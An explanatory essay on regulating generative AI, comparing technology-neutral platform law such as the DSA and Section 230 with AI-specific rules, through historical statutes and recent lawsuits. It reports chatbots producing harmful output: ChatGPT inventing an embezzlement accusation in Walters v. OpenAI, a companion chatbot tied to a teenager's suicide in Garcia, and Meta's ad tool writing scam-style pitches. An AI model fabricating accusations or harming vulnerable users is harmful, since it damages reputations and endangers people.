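# AI-Specific Rules or Existing Platform Law: Where Generative AI Should Be Regulated

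## What technology-neutral rules are and how platform law works

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video at a user's request. Lawmakers can write new rules for it or apply the laws that already cover search engines, social networks and other online services. Policymakers disagree about which is better. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe one group that regards general-purpose AI as fundamentally new and wants new laws and institutions for it, and another that prefers to adapt existing law. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had classed OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted shortly before ChatGPT appeared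 in 2022.

Platform law binds the company that runs a service. An AI-specific law can also bind the company that trained the service's model, even if that company never deals with the public.

A technology-neutral rule addresses an activity or its effects without naming the technical means. A technology-specific rule applies only where a particular technology is in use; in an AI-specific rule, that technology is AI. Whether a rule names a technology is a separate question from whether it belongs to a statute already in force or a new one, though people who argue about AI regulation often confuse the two. Laws exist in all four combinations.

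| | Added to or found in an existing statute | Written as a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-neutral** | Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices | EU Digital Services Act (2022), on online intermediaries |
| **Technology-specific** | 2018 revision of the EU Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which added rules for video-sharing platforms | EU AI Act (2024), on AI systems and models |

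Section 5 is the clearest example of a technology-neutral rule. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) point out in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, can use it against new technologies and business models without fear of exceeding its jurisdiction. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) was a new statute, but its drafters aimed for the same flexibility, and its preamble describes its requirements as "technology neutral".

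The examples in the lower row fit less exactly. Busch, in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, cites the 2018 revision as an example of sector-specific law, with new rules on how services such as YouTube must deal with illegal content. Those rules target a kind of service more than a technique, so they fit the cell loosely. A clause on chatbots added to a platform statute would fit better. The AI Act is technology-specific because it applies only to AI. However, Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, treats much of it as neutral within that field, since most of its duties depend on what a system is for and not on how it works.

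Whether a law is "new" or "existing" also depends on the date. The DSA was new in 2022, but it is existing law for anyone who wants to regulate chatbots in 2026. A common mistake in the debate is to confuse whether a law is new with whether it names a technology. Evidence that laws naming a technology age badly does not show that AI needs no new statute, because a new statute can be technology-neutral.

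### What neutrality means

Technology neutrality has been a guiding principle of EU regulation since the late 1990s. According to Ojanen, legislators first enacted it in a 2002 directive on electronic communications. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that its advocates use the concept "in a number of divergent senses" and asked whether it is as desirable as widely assumed.

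A technology-neutral law, in the most common sense, regulates the use and consequences of a technology rather than the technology itself. Ojanen credits this definition to Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, among others, and gives the example of emissions trading, which rewards companies for cutting carbon emissions by whatever method they choose. Engineers call this kind of rule a performance standard. A cap on the radio interference a network causes is one example, whereas a rule prescribing the network's equipment is a design standard. Maxwell and Bourreau think performance standards are generally better for innovation, but they note that a small company may have to guess which equipment will achieve the required result, and that the regulator spends more on checking. They accept that a performance standard may be the wrong tool where checking is hard and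 failure would be grave, as in a nuclear power plant. For an image generator, a performance standard would require keeping illegal pictures from reaching users, and a design standard would require installing a particular filter.

Neutrality can also mean that the law does not favour one technology over another. Before 2002, European telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules; the directive put them all under a single test drawn from competition law. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read the principle as a limit on regulators, who may influence a market but must not choose which technologies succeed in it. Some people defend the opposite policy, in which regulators do choose. In the 1990s European authorities imposed the GSM standard on mobile telephony to create a single market for handsets, and Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better.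 Equal treatment also does not guarantee equal results. Under the common test, regulators left mobile operators largely free in their dealings with consumers but imposed heavy duties on the old fixed-line companies.

In a third sense, technology neutrality means drafting laws without naming specific devices, so that the laws should remain applicable as devices change. Koops regards this as the most useful reading of the principle and argues that legislation should be abstract enough to last but still give people enough legal certainty about what they must do. The right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Koops suggests several ways to ease the tension, including open-ended wording, a mixture of abstract and concrete rules that legislators evaluate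 periodically, and legislation at several levels. Abstract laws still need detail, and Ojanen notes that the work of supplying it usually passes to agencies, courts and standards bodies. Until they have done it, companies may hold back. Maxwell and Bourreau report that established European telecoms operators complained of this problem when they could not tell how access rules would apply to new fibre networks.

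These meanings can conflict. Ojanen, building on Reed, separates two reasons for wanting a law to be neutral. One is longevity, which requires the law to extend to new products as they appear, and the other is innovation, which favors a narrower scope that leaves new products room. The DSA has drawn praise for both reasons. Its drafters wrote that neutral requirements would stimulate innovation, while Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see its neutrality confirmed by its ability to cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. An industry group and a consumer group may well want opposite things when they both call for technology-neutral AI rules.

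A deeper doubt is whether neutral treatment is neutral in effect. Hildebrandt (2013) argued that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for it, because a technology is never neutral, even if it is neither good nor bad in itself. Ojanen makes a similar case for AI. The neutrality principle developed in telecommunications, where the typical worry was an interrupted network. With AI, a model's size and architecture affect what it can do and what risks it brings, so a rule that ignores them may miss the source of the danger. This argument is strongest for harms that come from a model's abilities and weaker for harms such as defamation or fraud, where the victim's loss is much the same whatever tool the wrongdoer used.

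### The three working parts of platform law

Platform law governs intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or find information supplied by others. Keller and Barata write in *Digital Services Act* that the DSA creates both immunities and obligations, many of which apply only to particular categories of service. The broadest categories are conduits, which transmit data, caching services, which keep temporary copies, and hosting services, which store what users give them. An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public. Each statute has a scope definition that sets out which services it covers, and a company outside that definition has none of the duties below.

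**Liability shields.** A liability shield protects an intermediary from lawsuits or punishment over what others put on its service, sometimes on conditions. Without one, a company that carries millions of strangers' posts would risk a lawsuit over each of them. The EU set its conditions in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the DSA preserves the directive's main structures. Under the directive, a host was not liable for a user's illegal content if it did not know about the content, or if it acted quickly to remove it after finding out. Busch contrasts this with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects services whether they know or not. The directive also ruled out any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store. In *Google France v. Louis Vuitton* (2010) and *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the European Court of Justice added that a provider loses the EU shield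 if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

**Removal duties.** A removal duty requires a service to take down particular content once someone points it out. EdLaw's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* explains that the DSA requires every hosting service to run a notice-and-action mechanism. When someone reports an item, the service must assess it and remove it where the law requires. A well-founded notice also gives the host the knowledge that can end its liability shield. Deadlines vary with the law and the content. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours from a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a host has one hour from an authority's order, and it must let users complain and ask for their content back. Other EU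 and national laws, rather than the DSA, determine which content is illegal. The DSA's preamble gives the non-consensual sharing of private images as one example.

**Risk duties for large services.** Unlike shields and removal duties, which deal with single items, the DSA's highest tier deals with the design of a whole service. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* counts 28 of them. These companies must look for and reduce systemic risks, which in the DSA are risks to society from a large service. The European Commission lists the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Independent auditors examine the companies' work,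 and outside researchers can request data. A company must comply within four months of being notified of its designation. These duties apply without a complaint about a particular post, which may be their main advantage over removal for a service that creates content on demand.

These laws are technology-neutral, but they depend on a certain division of roles. A liability shield applies only if someone other than the service supplied the content, and a removal duty works only if there is a stored copy that the service can find and delete. Generative AI puts both conditions in doubt, because the user supplies a request and the software supplies the words or the picture.

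### Model, system and service

Rules for AI need to distinguish the model, the system and the service, whereas platform law has had little need to separate software from the service that runs on it. The model is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output. The system is the product that a developer builds around the model, with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. The service is the offer of that product to users. OpenAI supplies all three for ChatGPT, but each could come from a different company.

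The law can also distinguish between services within a single app. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network for the DSA's top tier but left out its private messaging.

The EU AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI model for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Once the builder releases such a model, other developers share control over it. Wang and colleagues explain that others can fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, without knowing how it was made. The builder may not know that they have done so or why. A filter on users' requests is part of the system around the model, so someone who copies only the model does not get the filter. Refusals that the builder trained into the model are copied with it, but a later developer may be able to train them away. A rule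 that requires safeguards therefore has to specify where they must be built in and who must maintain them.

### One image generator in three forms

A company could build an image generator into a social network, sell the same model as a standalone app, and release it as a file that users run themselves. Users of all three versions could make the same request for a fake intimate picture of a real person who has not agreed to it.

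In the social network, a user types the request and posts the result to other users. The network is already an online platform under the DSA, and Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, hold that publishing a synthetic picture has the same legal consequences as publishing any other. It is less clear how the DSA applies before publication. If the user makes the picture in a private exchange with the network's chatbot, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata expect that the DSA's rules for the main service would in principle not cover the exchange. Officials do treat integration as important, however. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is.

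The standalone app sends the picture to only one customer. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata concluded that standalone generative services do not fit the categories of conduit, caching or hosting, though they added that chatbots that search the internet were becoming hard to distinguish from ordinary search engines. That qualification does not apply to an app that only makes pictures. The app's status could change if the developer added a public gallery, because it would then store pictures and show them to everyone. However, the DSA does not treat a hosting service as an online platform when public display is a minor feature inseparable from another service, provided that the arrangement is not a way around the rules. That condition guards against regulatory arbitrage, in which a company changes a product's design or legal form to escape a rule while its effects stay the same.

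With the released file, users run the generator on their own computers. The website that distributes the file does not host the pictures. Only the user sees the request, and no company can receive a notice about the result, delete it or count the people who make such pictures each month. If the user posts the picture, the platform that carries it has its usual duties. Before then, the law can act only on the user, the distributor of the file, or the developer who trained and released the model.

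## How neutral and specific technology laws have aged

An image generator can move out of a law's reach when users run it on their own computers instead of on a social network. Similarly, home music recording moved in the 1990s from tape machines to personal computers, beyond the reach of an American statute that Congress had written for the machines. Supporters of technology-neutral law often cite such cases. They argue that a rule naming a technology goes out of date when people switch to another, that companies can redesign their products to escape it, and that it favors the designs already on the market when it was written. People who prefer specific rules reply that these tell companies more exactly what they must do and keep decisions with elected legislators, who have to return to the subject once the technology changes. Statutes from the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s are now old enough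 to test both sets of claims.

### Rules tied to a technique

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a bargain between record companies and electronics manufacturers. Record companies feared that digital tape would let anyone make perfect copies of a compact disc. Under the Act, manufacturers had to equip digital recorders with a system that blocked copies of copies and pay a royalty on each recorder and blank tape. In exchange, record companies could not sue consumers for using the recorders to copy music at home.

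These duties applied to "digital audio recording devices", machines whose recording function was mainly for copying digital music recordings. The Act defined a digital music recording as an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them, and excluded objects that held computer programs. The definition therefore covered compact discs but not computer hard drives.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files. The record companies' trade association sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Diamond. The Rio took its files from a hard drive, which was not a music recording under the Audio Home Recording Act because it also held programs. The computer was not a recording device either, because copying music was not its main purpose. Makers of MP3 players therefore owed no royalties and needed no copy controls,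 and Apple released the iPod two years later. In the Napster case of 2001, however, the same court held that the Act's protection for home copying did not extend to consumers who downloaded MP3s to their computers.

The statute aged badly, but its age was only part of the problem. As the court noted in the Rio case, the exclusion of computers came out of negotiations over the bill, and the computer industry would have opposed the Act without it. A neutral definition covering any device that copies music would have imposed royalties and copy controls on every personal computer, and Congress might well have passed no law at all.

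Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 gave legal force to signatures made with one technology, public-key cryptography, in which the signer uses a secret key and anyone can check the result with a matching public one. A state-licensed company had to certify that the key belonged to the signer, and a court would then presume the signature was genuine. Few people obtained certificates, because online sellers found that a typed name or a click was enough for most contracts.

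Congress took the opposite approach in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under that law, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract merely because it is electronic, and a signature can be any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Congress also limited the states' power to give one signing technology a better legal status than others. Utah repealed its act in 2006, but E-SIGN has not needed rewriting for new kinds of signing software because its definition of a signature depends on the signer's intent. However, E-SIGN does not specify how to prove who signed, so the parties to a dispute must settle that with ordinary evidence. Utah's act offered greater legal certainty, but few people thought that was worth the burden.

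A rule tied to a technique can also cover too much of a new technology. Whether the EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms applies to a plant depends on how the breeder altered it. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which produces mutations without inserting foreign genes. Breeders had for decades exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept the useful mutants, and according to the preamble, the exemption rests on the long safety record of such methods. In the 2010s breeders began to use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that can make a chosen change at a chosen place in the genome. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that plants edited with the newer methods were subject to the directive and did not qualify for the exemption.

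Two plants with the same mutation can therefore have different legal status. A breeder who produced the mutation by irradiation needs no authorization under the directive, but one who used CRISPR needs a risk assessment, an authorization and a label. The directive also gave breeders little certainty, since they had to wait for a court to decide how its list of techniques applied to a new one. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to treat many edited plants like conventional ones, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025.

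Supporters of the ruling can answer that the directive worked as intended. Its drafters chose precaution and reserved the exemption for methods with a long record, and the court thought the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes. Canada instead regulates plants with new traits, whatever method produced them. The two systems differ over whether the technique is good evidence of the risk. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about AI rules that depend on a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators can measure these properties easily, but they are often poor proxies for the harm a particular application may do.

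### The case for specific rules

Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued in detail for technology-specific rules in an article on surveillance law in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). Ohm thought lawmakers and scholars treated neutrality as a principle that hardly needed defending. He reconstructed the best arguments for it and then answered them.

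One argument for technological neutrality is that the law should be consistent and not distinguish between technologies that do the same thing. Ohm agrees, but adds that the law should treat different technologies differently, and that legislators have to study technologies to learn which ones are alike. For instance, US border agents may search a traveler's bags without any suspicion, and one scholar had argued that technological neutrality required the same rule for laptops. The answer depends entirely on whether a laptop is enough like a pad of paper, and Ohm objects that appealing to neutrality after comparing the two counts the same point twice.

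Supporters of neutral laws also argue that legislatures cannot keep up with technical change. Ohm replies that a neutral law avoids covering too little by covering too much, citing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. It requires "telecommunications carriers" to build their systems so that police with legal authority can tap them. Congress was worried about digital telephone switches, which were defeating wiretaps, and its hearings dealt almost entirely with those. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Libraries and universities objected that they would have to build surveillance access into their own networks, but they lost in court. A supporter of neutrality would say the law had worked as intended, while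 Ohm thinks it had been extended beyond the evidence Congress considered when passing it.

Supporters of neutrality also doubt that legislators understand technology well enough to write detailed rules about it. Ohm responds that someone else must then decide how a neutral law applies. A 1986 statute on pen registers, devices that record whom a person calls, covered "numbers dialed". In 2001 Congress changed this to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also fits the internet. Government lawyers could then decide how the statute applied to each new kind of network without asking Congress. These lawyers often understand the technology no better than legislators do, and they work for the agencies that want the information.

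Ohm proposes a "technology sunset", in which a rule tied to a technology lapses when people stop using that technology, because the facts behind the rule have then changed. Legislators sometimes give a law an expiry date so that they will have to reconsider it, but they must guess the date, and may waste time renewing a good law or leave a bad one in force too long. The old wording on pen registers carried over from landlines to cordless and then mobile phones without Congress acting, since all of them dial numbers. The wording fitted the internet poorly, and Ohm thinks the shift to the internet was the right time for a new debate.

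Laws can describe a technology more or less specifically. Around 2000 the FBI was using a tool called Carnivore to capture internet traffic. In 2001 Congress required agents to report to a court when they used such a device on a "packet-switched data network". A year later it added another reporting duty that named the product, by then called DCS-1000. Ohm regards the product name as a mistake and "software" as far too broad. He suggests wording one or two steps above the most specific level, such as "packet-capture device". By the same method, a legislator worried about fake intimate pictures would write "image generator" rather than the name of an app.

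Technology sunsets are safe only if a more general rule still covers the harm after the specific one lapses. In surveillance that rule is the Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, which Ohm acknowledges courts now read in a largely technology-neutral way. Telephone and internet companies also hesitate to help with unauthorized surveillance because their customers might sue. In music, the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover MP3s, but record companies used ordinary copyright law to defeat Napster.

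The old statutes only weakly support the idea that expiry forces a review. Congress never rewrote the recording act's definition after the Rio ruling, and an appeals court was still applying it to car stereos in 2020. The Commission took five years after the 2018 judgment on gene editing to propose a new law. Congress updated the pen register statute, but did so in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the government was asking for wider powers. Lawmakers probably review a lapsed rule when someone with influence needs a new one.

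Ohm's worry about delegation is also less troubling for laws that regulate companies. A vague surveillance statute gives discretion to the agencies it is supposed to restrain, while a vague rule for companies usually gives it to a regulator or a court. Ojanen still finds the problem in the EU AI Act, where private standards bodies turn general requirements for high-risk systems into technical detail. Industry has a strong position in those bodies and the public sees little of their work, although the requirements concern fundamental rights. Many companies then assess their own compliance. Ojanen accepts that this makes the law more flexible but thinks it moves political choices out of parliament, and cites Ohm in support of more specific legislation where democratic oversight matters.

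### Neutral laws that lasted

The EU's 2002 telecoms framework, which applied a common competition test to all networks, is the best example for supporters of neutrality. Its definition of a network covered the transmission of signals by wire, radio, optical fiber or any other electromagnetic means. That definition has not become obsolete, even though fiber has since replaced much of the copper in Europe and mobile networks have gone from their second generation to their fifth. The framework also included a list of markets for regulators to examine, which the Commission could revise without new legislation. The list shrank from 18 entries in 2003 to seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. Ojanen credits neutrality with much of this success, but notes that EU lawmakers have become less committed to it.

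Messaging was harder to fit into the framework, which covered a service only if it consisted wholly or mainly of conveying signals. Email and chat apps did much of what telephone companies had done, but they sent messages over internet connections that other companies supplied. In 2019 the European Court of Justice held that Gmail was outside the definition and that SkypeOut, a paid service for calling ordinary telephone numbers, was inside it. The EU had already adopted a new code in 2018, with a separate category for services that let people communicate with each other. The old definition did not favor any technology, but its drafters had assumed that the company providing a communication service would also convey the signals.

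American copyright law has the opposite problem, since its neutral wording has reached further than many people think it should. The Copyright Act of 1976 covers copies made "by any method now known or later developed". Reading a printed book doesn't make a copy, but a computer has to load a file into its memory before anyone can use it. In 1993 an appeals court held that loading a program counts as copying, which gave copyright owners control over an ordinary act of use without any change to the Act's wording. Congress had to add an exception in 1998 so that repair companies could switch on their customers' machines.

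Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenged the premise behind neutral drafting that treating old and new technologies equally will keep a copyright statute from going out of date. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to that article, accepts much of the critique but attributes some of the errors to judges who did not apply neutrality faithfully. Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, keeps the ideal but argues that a neutral copyright law must rebalance rights and interests as circumstances change, rather than only extend existing rights to each new technology. Courts can do some of that rebalancing, but this gives them the kind of discretion that Ohm wanted legislators to keep.

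Neutral wording does not prevent regulatory arbitrage either. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers without paying the broadcasters. The Copyright Act required it to get permission to perform programs "to the public", so it gave each viewer a separate antenna and copy of the program, and argued that every transmission was private. The US Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, largely because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under the Act in 1976. The Court could look past the engineering, as supporters of neutrality would hope, but three dissenting justices objected that resemblance to cable gave later companies no clear test.

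The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 has outlasted the videocassette. Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, traces the Act to a newspaper story about 146 videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. It prohibits a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos a customer has obtained. The term is dated, but its definition covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and in 2012 a federal court in California held that streaming could count. The privacy group EPIC (2026), in *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection*, describes an amendment passed that year, nicknamed the "Netflix Amendment", as an update for the internet. The amendment made it easier for customers to consent online to sharing what they watched, but did not change the definition of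 a provider.

The latest dispute is about a different word, "consumer". Only a consumer can sue under the Act, which defines one as a renter, purchaser or subscriber of goods or services from the provider. Michael Salazar, who had subscribed to an online newsletter, accuses the media company Paramount of giving Facebook a record of the videos he watched. He wants $2,500 in damages for himself and for each person in the same position. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that one appeals court rejected his claim because the newsletter was not audiovisual material, and that a second court reads the statute the same way. Other appeals courts have allowed such claims. The question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) is whether subscribing to any of the company's goods or services makes someone a consumer.

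Reporters interpreted the October 14, 2026 argument differently. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with Salazar, though several justices seemed inclined to limit such suits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized the justices' concern that a broad reading would depart from the Act's original purpose and bring a flood of litigation. The Court had not ruled by early December.

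That concern resembles Ohm's about the wiretap law. In 1988 a disclosure meant a shop handing over a customer's list. Many businesses now put video on their websites, which can automatically report visitors' viewing to another company. The law's open wording preserved the privacy right after the technology changed, but it also preserved a penalty that Congress had set with video stores in mind.

### How the choice of cases matters

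Lawyers and scholars tell these stories because each supports an argument, so the stories don't show how often either kind of law fails. A statute that works attracts little attention, unlike one that misses a new product and leads to a lawsuit people remember. For example, the US ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles, in force since 1996, is about as technology-specific as a rule can be, but it rarely comes up in debates about neutrality.

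Comparisons are also difficult because the laws differ in more than their wording. Utah's statute and E-SIGN come closest to a fair test, since legislators wrote them five years apart to address the same problem. But Utah's statute also set up a licensing system and required signers to obtain certificates, which could have deterred people however it defined a signature. Survival is also a doubtful measure of success. The 1994 wiretap law is still in force, but police and critics disagree about whether that is a good thing.

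People sometimes dispute whether a law has aged at all. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set stricter rules for tapping cables than for intercepting satellite signals. From 2006, US officials urged Congress to remove the distinction. They said that nearly all overseas calls went by satellite in 1978, and that the later move to fiber had accidentally brought foreigners' calls under the stricter rules. Congress largely agreed to the change in 2008. But Kate Martin and Lisa Graves of the Center for National Security Studies, an advocacy group, had testified that telephone companies still relied on undersea cables in the 1970s and laid new ones the year after the Act passed. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, also found the official history exaggerated. If these critics were right, Congress may have had good reason in 1978 to treat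 cables and satellites differently. Ohm could not establish which account was true, and suspected that legislators had not looked into it closely because they already believed the law should be neutral.

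## Liability shields and content that a model writes

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is another old law whose main clause doesn't name a technology. Congress passed it in 1996, when people talked online mostly on bulletin boards, and courts have since applied the clause unchanged to search engines, social networks and dating apps. Whether it covers a chatbot or an image generator depends on who courts decide supplied the content.

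### How Section 230 works

Two New York cases led to Section 230. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was no more responsible for a defamatory newsletter than a bookshop would be. In 1995 a state judge treated its rival Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous post, partly because Prodigy screened its boards for offensive language. A service that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote the law to remove that disincentive.

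The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), quotes the main clause and explains how to apply it. A company that wants the protection must show three things:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service". Almost any website or app qualifies, and plaintiffs rarely dispute this point.
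2. The lawsuit treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of the information. A claim that the company broke a specific promise of its own may fall outside the shield.
3. The information came from "another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

A company that meets these conditions keeps the shield even if it knew about the content. The shield has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking. The company must prove that it meets the conditions, so a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that leave one of them in dispute.

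The words "in part" matter most for generative AI. A company and a user can both be providers of the same sentence, so the company does not keep the shield merely because the user contributed to the text.

The leading case on shared authorship is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what kind of roommate they would accept. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. Under the court's test, a service is a co-developer of unlawful content when it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers and using them to filter searches, but not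 by providing an open comment box where users could write what they liked.

The court also explained that a website keeps its shield if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. The shield depends on whether the service supplied the part that makes the content illegal, however small that part is.

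### Bouck and Suddeth

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in San Francisco applied this test to two lawsuits over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The ads in both schemes appeared to show a respected financial figure offering stock tips. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups where scammers urged them to buy a Chinese penny stock. Accomplices sold their own shares once the price had risen.

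The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors whose stock rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days and then fell to 15 cents, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). They put their losses at more than $300 million and argued that Meta had helped make the ads. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, describes the three tools at issue. One chose the images and layout likely to perform best, and another mixed an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write text and alter images. A Reuters journalist had tested it by requesting an ad that asked whether people were interested in making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced variations on that line and also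 new lines, including an invitation to stop living from paycheck to paycheck and earn a steady weekly income from a "proven system".

Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed. The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta took part by "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text", and he held that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation.

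In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial professionals sued over ads in which scammers had used their names and faces. They alleged that scammers had uploaded the finished material and that Meta was at fault for showing the ads to the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint, following earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that recommendations and notifications are tools for spreading other people's content, not content themselves. The plaintiffs also invoked the exception for intellectual property, but in the Ninth Circuit it covers only established federal rights such as copyrights and trademarks. State laws against using someone's likeness do not qualify, which weakens them against a platform that merely carries a deepfake.

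The two rulings distinguish writing an ad from distributing it, but both addressed the plaintiffs' allegations before anyone had tested the evidence. The scams were so alike that Meta's AI may have been used on the ads in both cases. Seeborg let the *Suddeth* plaintiffs file a new complaint, and the law firm Finnegan suggested that they could use *Bouck* as a guide. At this early stage, the shield may depend on how well the plaintiffs' lawyers know Meta's advertising tools.

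Lawyers disagree about how far *Bouck* goes. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading in which the shield covers text that a model copies word for word from a user or a source, but not any newly generated material. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think Meta should have kept its protection. They argue that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

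That argument fits a tool that arranges or distributes what users supply, but it is less convincing for one that writes. Software can treat every customer alike and still produce a false sentence that no customer wrote. The Katten lawyers' argument about the source of the fraud is stronger. The central lie in the *Bouck* ads was that a well-known banker endorsed the scheme, and the scammers seem to have supplied that claim themselves. On a strict reading of *Roommates.com*, the investors would eventually have had to show which false statements came from Meta's software and that those statements helped to deceive them.

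They never got the chance, because Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on June 11, 2026, on other grounds. A 1998 statute bars large class actions under state law over misrepresentations connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta relied on the theory that had defeated its shield. It argued that if it had helped to write the ads, the lawsuit was about its own false statements that led people to buy shares, which is a matter for federal securities law. Seeborg agreed. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The investors could still try a federal securities claim, but that is unlikely, according to Eric Goldman's blog, because such claims are hard to plead.

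*Roommates.com* ended in much the same way. Four years after the website lost its shield, the company won because the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to choosing a roommate. Losing the shield only means that a plaintiff may try to prove a case under ordinary law.

### Chatbots without the shield

The two best-known American lawsuits over chatbots did not depend on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a gun-rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled money from the group. The journalist did not believe the accusation and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law. The judge found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the story as fact, because he had seen warnings that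 ChatGPT could be wrong and had quickly established that the story was false. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot character. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

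Perhaps the companies avoided Section 230 because they expected to lose on it and did not want the precedent. *Walters* is evidence that a generative service without a shield would not have to pay for every false sentence, because American defamation law already requires fault, and usually harm. The case was easy for OpenAI, though, since the only person who read the false output knew it was false. A false answer that an employer believed would be a harder test of the law.

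### Claims about design

*Garcia* was largely a complaint about how the company had built its app, and courts have increasingly allowed such complaints against social networks too. In an important early case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim by parents that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, had encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. The claim concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on whether anyone had posted a picture.

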